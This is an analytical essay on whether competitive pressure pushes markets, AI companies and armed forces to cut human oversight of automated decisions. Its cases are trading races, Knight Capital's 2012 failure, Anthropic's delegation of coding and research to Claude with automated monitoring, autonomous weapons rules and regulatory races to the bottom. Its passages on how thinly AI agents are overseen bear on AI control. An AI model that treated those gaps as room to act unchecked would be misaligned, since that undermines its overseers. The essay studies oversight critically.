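Aquilina and colleagues measured how common such races are. They obtained nine weeks of messages from 2015 between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data leave out, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put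 it first. An average race was worth about £2, yet the researchers estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets.

Claim A looks right for this kind of decision. A firm that waited 200 milliseconds for a person to react would take 20,000 times as long as the usual winning margin and lose every race. But the decision is narrow. People can still choose a program's strategy and how much money it may risk, and these studies give no evidence that firms ever wanted a person to approve each trade.

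The evidence gives less support to Claim B, that everyone who delegates ends up worse off than if all had kept humans. Aquilina and colleagues write that electronic trading has on the whole made markets cheaper to use. Races offset part of that gain. By the researchers' figures, an investor who traded £10,000 of shares paid about £3 in trading costs, roughly 50p of it due to races, so ending the races would cut the cost by 17%. Investors are therefore worse off than they would be in a better-designed electronic market, but probably better off than when people handled the trades. The trading firms have their own costs, including microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges, and it is unknown whether they would have earned more in a market run by people.

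### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose a rule that would end the race for speed without bringing people back. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. If one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another, its lead matters only when news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time if intervals last a tenth of a second. Otherwise both firms' orders go into the same auction, and the firm that offers the better price wins.

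Unlike a helmet rule, which makes every player wear a helmet, a batch auction lets firms keep their fast machines but makes them much less useful against rivals. In the delegation game, this is like reducing the value of a lead from 3 to almost nothing. Such a rule is also easier to check than human approval, because the exchange runs the auction itself without having to inspect any firm.

No treaty governs this. Exchanges design their own markets, and national regulators approve or reject changes. Several exchanges have proposed "speed bumps", short delays meant to reduce the advantage of speed, and regulators have had to rule on some of them. This supports the view that national law and private rule-makers have the power to deal with a race, but they had not ended this one. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators in 2021 on what rules, if any, would be appropriate,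 and a treaty would not have resolved that disagreement.

Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep their current market design. On its website, the investment firm a16z crypto describes a talk in which Budish discussed how modern exchanges make money from data and speed, and how this affects their willingness to change that design. An exchange that made speed worthless would have less to sell, whereas the hockey league had no such income from players who went without helmets.

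In the London data, six firms won 82% of the races, but being few did not lead them to stop racing. Hila recounts the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups find it easier than large ones to act in their common interest. Antitrust law may have discouraged these firms from agreeing to stop, and some may have expected to keep winning.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a mistake in its own software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had updated its order system for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the check for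 whether an order was complete out of this code, without testing the remaining code. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders after it should have stopped, and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight's software followed its code but not the company's intentions, so it is an example of unreliable automation rather than obedient AI. Knight's loss corresponds to *r*, which in the delegation game is the damage a company suffers from its own system's failures. Other traders got better or worse prices than they should have, but Knight bore most of the losses, and its parent company merged with another trading company within a year.

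Competition is also a doubtful explanation for the missing check. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the update, and that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. The check would have taken a little time before the update went live and would not have slowed any trades. Knight was preparing for a programme that opened on the morning of the disaster, which may have added some pressure, but the SEC blamed poor controls in its order.

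People were watching throughout, but they didn't prevent the failure. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. The firm's main monitoring tool relied entirely on someone noticing a problem, and it could not stop orders. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would halt trading. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

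An automatic limit would have worked better at Knight than the people on the loop, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for circuit breakers. People could have helped most by acting in advance, checking the update and setting a limit that the machine could not exceed. An American rule already required such controls. The SEC (2013) announced its first penalty under the rule, a $12 million fine that was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

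### How much AI companies delegate

AI companies are a more recent test, since they have the best systems and fierce competitors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering put the proportion above 90% for September, and each engineer's daily output of code at over 45 times the 2024 level. The latter figure appears in the title of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

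An engineer who reads and approves Claude's code has delegated the writing but not the decision to use it. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing, but it is hard to see how they could review everything as carefully as before. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading other people's changes in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much code with the same care.

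Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed code changes. A test on past code suggested the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened. A company in that position can slow down or let more code through with only an automated reviewer's approval.

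A second figure comes closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One Claude model studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate one rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the work with full autonomy.

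The supervision is mostly automated. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. At this scale, people oversee the agents by choosing what the systems look for and reading a very small sample.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. It also found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. These findings appear to conflict with the other company's, but the two companies measured different things, and both sets of figures could be true of the same firm.

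| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of Anthropic's code, September 2026 | Whether Claude wrote the code | Whether a person read it before it went into use |
| 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 | Whether Claude did most of a task under supervision | How closely anyone supervised |
| 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes, October 2026 | Whether a person steered or contributed | Whether a person approved the other 12% |

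None of these figures shows why the companies delegate. They plainly do so largely because it is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Even a company with no rivals would want that work done. Delegation also grew as the system improved. By Anthropic's measure, with Claude as the judge, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

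There are also some signs of competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over building better AI. In his reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone and thinks most of its proposals for pacing development have to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also expects that its published figures would change if AI companies coordinated on pace. Its position resembles that of the hockey player who would wear a helmet if everyone had to. This is still weak evidence for Claim A, because a company selling shares has reason to stress both its competition and what its product can do, and because slower development would not necessarily involve more people in the company's decisions.

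Rivalry also makes the figures harder to check. The research group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

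### What a person adds, and what it costs

The oversight cost depends partly on how much extra output a firm gets by delegating to AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of this, and Anthropic itself says they almost certainly overstate the gain. When each engineer was producing 8 times as much code as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some METR colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which the company thought somewhat too high. These are estimates of the gain from using AI, and a firm would still get part of that gain if it kept a person approving the results.

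Keeping a person involved can also affect quality. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as judging whether an image is fake, and to do better on creative work.

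The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their averages are a poor guide to current systems, and the pattern in their results matters more. If that pattern still holds, human approval now lowers quality more than it did, because AI has overtaken people at more tasks. This would be true even where nobody is in a hurry, so it would be a mistake to treat delay as the main drawback of oversight.

Newer evidence on research decisions comes from Anthropic, which found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unhelpful path. It asked various models what they would have done next, and another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. These figures show Claude improving quickly at a job that a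 supervisor might otherwise do, but they don't show that it usually has better judgement, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. The comparison also didn't test what would have happened if the researcher had seen Claude's suggestion before deciding, which an employer needs to know when choosing whether to keep a supervisor.

In a large medical trial, radiologists and AI worked well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, AI helped radiologists read the scans and decided which ones needed a second reader. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more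 false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. That implies about 1.1 human readings per scan instead of 2, so the hospitals removed almost half the human effort and still kept a radiologist in every decision. The trial is encouraging for anyone who hopes that oversight can survive, because it shows that keeping people can be compatible with better results. But it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it could not test whether the remaining radiologist made the results better or worse. The clinics were also not competing for patients by reading scans faster, so the trial does not show whether a hospital under that pressure would keep its radiologists.

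### Pressure or plain usefulness

The best evidence for Claim A would be a firm that removed reviewers it valued because rivals without reviewers were gaining an advantage, with board minutes or emails from the time recording that reason. Neither the trading studies nor the AI companies' figures include such a firm. Removing a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would not count, because the firm would give up no real control.

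The timing of delegation would also help show whether usefulness or competition drives it. Firms driven by usefulness should delegate soon after a system becomes reliable, whatever their competitors do, while firms driven by competition should delegate soon after a rival does, sometimes before they trust the system. Comparing similar firms that face different amounts of competition would be even better evidence. For example, two hospital groups, one with no local competitor and one with several, might buy the same software in the same month. If both stopped requiring a doctor's approval at the same rate, competition would probably not be the cause.

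The most direct test of whether competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI would be to remove that pressure and see which firms return to human oversight. A regulator could require human approval from every firm in a market for a year and then lift the rule. Firms that had wanted human approval all along should welcome the rule and ask to keep it, while firms that had delegated for convenience should complain from the first day. Batch auctions, which remove the reward for speed, would be a poor version of this test. Firms would probably keep their trading programs anyway because these would still be cheaper than people.

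## Evidence from armed forces and their suppliers

If competition removes people from decisions anywhere, it should do so in war, because an army that waits for a person to decide can lose soldiers or the war itself, while a trading firm that waits loses a sale. But commanders have several reasons to leave a decision to a machine, and only some of them depend on whether the enemy has done the same. An agreement to keep humans in decisions could relieve the pressure to match the enemy, but it could not give a person more time to respond to an incoming shell.

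### Seconds to react

The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system (C-RAM) protects American bases by shooting down incoming rockets and shells. If its radar detects a rocket three kilometres away travelling at 300 metres per second, the crew have ten seconds before it lands. They may have time to stop the gun if it is tracking a friendly helicopter, but not to study each rocket before approving a shot. How much they control depends on the setting, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* cites C-RAM as a weapon that could fit several official categories of autonomy.

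The task itself led to this delegation. A mortar crew with no computers puts defenders under the same pressure, and would do so even if both sides had promised to keep humans in every decision. AI could help an enemy coordinate a saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than the defences can handle, but defenders needed automatic fire long before that was possible.

Automated air defences have also killed friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which automate much of the work of identifying and tracking missiles, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The US Army kept the automation because no crew could intercept a ballistic missile without it.

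### Jammed radio links

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that the jamming made AI-enabled weapons necessary. Ukraine used such weapons in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pilots chose the final targets on their screens, but a drone that lost its signal could still adjust its course, recognise targets with its camera and explode on impact.

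A pilot who picks which aircraft to hit has made the main decision, much like a soldier who fires a guided missile. Russia's V2U, by contrast, can reportedly choose a target and strike it without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it in 2025 as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack.

In both cases, the pressure to delegate came from the enemy's jammers rather than from the enemy's own delegation. Ukraine would have wanted drones that could finish an attack alone even if a person had piloted every Russian drone. Jamming does not always force people out, because both armies also fly drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. The cable adds weight and limits where the drone can go, so keeping a person in control this way reduces range and payload.

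Weapons that choose their own targets are also older than the current rivalry over AI. Israel's Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

### More targets than people

The United States used an AI-powered system, Maven, to help choose targets in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

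A person needs enough time to make that decision well. If an officer spends 15 minutes checking each target, a thousand targets take 250 hours, or about thirty officers working eight-hour shifts. That is a small expense for a force whose cruise missiles can each cost over a million dollars, so having many targets is a poor reason to hurry approval in a planned air campaign. But if a thousand drones each find something to attack within the same five minutes, checking them all would take hundreds of people at once.

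The American company Anduril sells its Altius drones to work in teams under one person's command. Just Security reports that the drones can carry out a whole mission alone, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. This counts against a simple version of Claim A, because the military kept human approval even though the weapon could work without it. But the military may not have faced an enemy that made the delay a serious disadvantage.

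Numbers come closest to the kind of pressure a treaty could relieve, because they depend partly on being faster than the other side. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the advantage of completing the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) before an adversary does. If both armies double their speed, neither gains a lead, as with trading firms. But Cooper presented the AI tools as a way to act before the enemy could react, not as an answer to Iranian AI, and a military would want that advantage even if its rivals had no AI.

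### What the rivals are doing

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If they mean it, and would otherwise hold back, the situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. But they are describing a future choice, and they have an interest in keeping their options open. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke less conditionally when he said, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026).

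The V2U is reasonable evidence that an adversary, Russia, has fielded a weapon able to work without an operator, although the description comes from Ukraine, which Russia was attacking. It does not show how often Russian forces use the weapon without an operator, or whether they would have preferred to keep one.

There is much less public evidence on China. Before the Pentagon revised its own policy in 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations pointed to China's focus on increasingly autonomous military systems, but that focus doesn't show who approves an attack. At the Geneva talks, China has proposed prohibiting only a narrow class of weapons, defined partly by the condition that nobody can stop them once they start. A Chinese weapon with an off switch could therefore choose its own targets without being banned.

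American planners have little public evidence that China is keeping humans involved in its military decisions, and this uncertainty can weaken oversight. Even in an assurance game, where each side prefers to keep human oversight if the other does, the planners would need to be confident that China was doing so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires the weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

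| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Closest everyday term | Does it need special senior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

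The defensive exception covers systems such as C-RAM when they protect a base against an attack that leaves little time to react. For other autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. Among other things, they check that it can stay within the area and time its commander intended, and that it stops or requests further instructions if it cannot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Congress must now receive notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

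The service also explains that "human judgment" means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not controlling it by hand. A commander might exercise that judgment by sending an autonomous drone to a particular valley for an hour. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. American officials left it vague deliberately because they think the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

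The United States therefore has no ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous *offensive* weapon, and says there are no known reports that the military has deployed one. This is consistent with the lack of a ban, because a weapon can be legal and still lack approval. A policy of this kind also leaves the decision to one government. The president can order a change to it, as he did in 2026.

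### The dispute over definitions

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how he would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

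The deadline was in early September. December reports on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons mentioned no new version, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to current policy.

People disagree about what the update should define. Just Security wants it to clarify the existing categories and gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person chose. If so, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no special approval, even though nobody has looked at the tank it hits.

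*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the whole "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, should count as a weapon system. The current categories depend mostly on what happens after someone launches a weapon, so a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not count as autonomous, even if AI proposed the coordinates and an officer approved them in five seconds.

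This gap matters for Claim A because people may lose control at the planning stage first. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian report on a Bloomberg investigation, revised American doctrine describes a larger future role for AI in selecting targets. An army could follow that doctrine, comply with Directive 3000.09 and still leave its officers little to decide.

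### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would put it at the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. Hegseth had earlier told Congress about a more modest "sub-unified" command, Common Dreams reported.

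Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on a memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

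The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost. Hegseth compared this to the English longbows that defeated armoured French knights at Agincourt. This does not require removing people from decisions, since a pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned drone. But the more drones the command buys, the harder it will be to find a pilot for each one. The plan is better evidence that large numbers of drones create pressure to do without human approval than that the United States has decided to give it up.

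### The school at Minab

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI increasingly finds and recommends targets, and the witnesses feared that this leaves people too little time to intervene.

Much of this concern stems from the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the American campaign. The Intercept (2026) reported that it killed at least 175 people, most of them children. An American military investigation preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. The military had used coordinates that were long out of date and mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring naval base.

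People who spoke to Semafor blamed humans and old data, not AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to suspect a mistake. Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting platform to recheck the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

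If those sources are right, people were involved in the decision and went ahead despite a warning from the software. That makes Minab a better example of approval without meaningful human control than of a machine choosing the wrong target on its own, because a reviewer had the authority to stop the strike but lacked either the information or the will to use it. The case also shows why a rule that requires only a human signature might change little, and why some proposals make the time available for review a legal test. But no public finding establishes that AI's speed caused the failure, or that competition with Iran's forces made the hurry necessary.

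People can also make mistakes with far better information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos allowed the platoon to fire. It hit the wrong position and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but opposes letting it decide whether to fire in close ground combat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, where there is less to confuse a sensor.

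He argues that AI calculates probabilities but cannot judge what a crouching child or a figure in a window intends. That is a reason to keep people involved only as long as it is true. The argument would be much weaker if a system misjudged intent less often than a platoon twenty hours into a firefight.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Anthropic used a similar argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, the most public test so far of a supplier's promise to restrict military AI. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In negotiations, the Pentagon turned this into a demand that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes".

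Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, said in late February that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department wanted neither but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

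On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* describes the contract as a replacement for Anthropic's. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement in early March to more explicitly rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans.

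Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the dispute was still going on in June, when the president's memorandum barred AI companies from deciding on their own to withdraw a deployed model from military use.

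One company held back and lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, as the treaty's supporters predict. They also predict that such a refusal denies the military nothing, but this case may not show that, because OpenAI claimed to have secured similar limits. If it did, the Pentagon faces much the same restrictions after changing suppliers.

The wording of the weapons limit makes that doubtful. On paper, at least, OpenAI's restraint was weaker than the first company's. The contract language OpenAI published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval of each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a more practical barrier,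 but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons elsewhere.

The pressure on Anthropic also differed from that in the delegation game, where a rival forces a player to loosen its limits by delegating more decisions. Here a single powerful customer, the Pentagon, demanded the right to decide and punished Anthropic for refusing. A treaty among states might bind the Pentagon, but so could an American law. There is no evidence that the Pentagon was waiting to use Claude in a particular autonomous weapon, so the case shows who won an argument over contract terms, not that any human lost a role in a decision.

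Amodei's reason for refusing, that fully autonomous weapons are unreliable, matters more in the long run. Unreliability corresponds to a high *r* in the delegation game. If better AI brought *r* close to zero, Anthropic's stated case against these weapons would no longer apply.

Anthropic's refusal on surveillance is different, because a system that spied on Americans without error would be more dangerous than one that made mistakes. The company objected to what its customer might want, so its promise can hold even as the technology improves. Anthropic kept that promise through the designation and the lawsuits. But a supplier can only withhold its own product. The limit would have to bind the Pentagon itself to stop it from buying the same service elsewhere, and Congress has begun to consider such rules.

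## Whether states undercut each other's oversight rules

A law that bound the Pentagon, or every company in a country, would stop suppliers from undercutting each other, but the government that passed it would still have foreign rivals. Claim C, that only binding international rules can keep humans in decisions, depends on governments weakening such laws, or never passing them, because other states have looser ones. Economists have looked for this pattern in other fields, and AI laws in Europe and the United States now provide some direct evidence.

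### How rules weaken and how they spread

*Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the theory of a race to the bottom to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined it in 1788. In this theory, a rule raises firms' costs, and some firms move to a country without the rule or lose sales to competitors there. To keep jobs and tax revenue, the government relaxes the rule or stops enforcing it, and its neighbours then face the same choice. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) adds that a race can start without any firm moving, if politicians believe that investors prefer weak standards. Competition may also cause *regulatory chill*, in which states keep their rules but don't improve them.

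Military rules could weaken without any firm moving, if a government fears losing a war to an enemy with faster weapons.

Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's limits on car exhaust influenced other places. Carmakers built cars that met the limits so they could sell in California, and then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford expects a rule to spread if the market is large, its regulators are capable and willing to be strict, and companies cannot escape the rule by moving. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for a company than maintaining several.

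An EU rule on AI that screens job applicants meets most of these conditions. An employer who needs staff in Lyon has to hire them in Lyon, so the software company cannot avoid the rule by moving abroad. But following one standard everywhere may not be cheaper. A software company can require human approval in Europe and switch it off elsewhere with a single setting, whereas a carmaker needs different parts to build a dirtier car. The rule could therefore survive in Europe without spreading.

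A rule on how companies manage themselves is easier to avoid, because a company can move its headquarters, or let a foreign subsidiary make the decisions, without losing its European customers. Customers might prefer a company that keeps people in charge, much as some pay more for goods from countries that protect workers, but they would need a way to check which companies do. Of the civilian rules a treaty might cover, those on management decisions seem the easiest to undercut and the least likely to spread.

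### Unions and foreign investment

Labour standards are a useful comparison because, like oversight rules, they regulate what happens inside a firm. Davies and Vadlamannati studied 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, using an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on striking or joining a union. The index scores a country's laws separately from its practices. They tested whether each country's score followed the average score of all other countries, weighted by the size of their economies.

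When all other countries' scores fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) lowered a country's own score by 3.8%.

With a response of 0.41, each round of cuts is smaller than the last. If something lowers every country's score by one point, the countries' reactions to each other lower scores by a further 0.41, then 0.17, and so on, for a total fall of about 1.7 points, leaving aside effects in later years. If a single country accounts for a tenth of the average that others respond to, a one-point cut in its score lowers theirs by only about 0.04. If oversight rules followed the same pattern, a small country that let companies automate freely would affect others much less than a large economy that did so.

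The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and finds that competition affects the enforcement of labor laws more than the laws themselves. In the working paper's main estimates, countries responded clearly to each other's practices but not to each other's laws. Governments could keep a respectable law and ignore violations. A government could do the same with AI oversight by requiring a person to approve each decision but never checking whether that person had time to read it.

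In the working paper, countries that had ratified two International Labour Organization conventions, on freedom of association and collective bargaining, also tended to have better laws but worse practices. This is awkward for supporters of a treaty. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found, in only one of their two datasets, worse practices among countries that had ratified the freedom of association convention. Neither study set out to measure the conventions' effects, so the results are a reason for caution about treaties but don't prove that they fail.

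The evidence for a race to the bottom has weaknesses. Countries whose scores move together might be copying each other's improvements, so Davies and Vadlamannati inferred a race to the bottom partly from the overall fall in scores. The relationship also reversed when they replaced a steady time trend with a separate adjustment for each year. They argue that the reversal comes from how the weighted average is constructed. The response was strongest in countries with weak standards, where a typical fall among similar countries lowered scores by 5.1%. Countries with stronger standards showed a clear response only in practices, of 0.8%.

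Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked only at countries whose export competitors' practices had worsened, to separate bad examples from good ones. They gave more weight to competitors that sold similar products in large volumes. In samples of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, they found no sign that countries let their own practices worsen in response. They also found no regulatory chill in a further test.

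Both teams could be right, because one studied competition for investment and the other studied competition for export sales. If oversight rules worked the same way, a government might loosen them to attract the headquarters of automated companies but not to help its exporters. However, the cost of human oversight might rise as foreign factories buy faster computers, while the cost of protecting unions does not, so past behaviour could understate the pressure on governments.

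### Bank capital

Banking provides the best example of states agreeing on a common rule without a treaty. A bank's capital absorbs its losses, but a bank with less capital can often lend more cheaply, so a country that requires more risks putting its own banks at a disadvantage. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, approved the Basel Capital Accord, which the committee released in July 1988. It called on banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets by the end of 1992. One of the regulators' aims was to let banks from different countries compete on equal terms, according to *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998).

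KNF, the Polish financial regulator, explains in *International organizations* that the Basel Committee's guidelines are not legally binding. Even so, virtually every country with active international banks introduced the committee's 1988 capital standard. In September 1993, the committee confirmed that the G10 banks with substantial international business met the minimum capital requirement.

This counts against the word "binding" in Claim C, but other factors helped the accord succeed. The United States and Britain had proposed a joint standard in 1987, and foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London. A bank's capital ratio is also a number that lenders and investors can compare.

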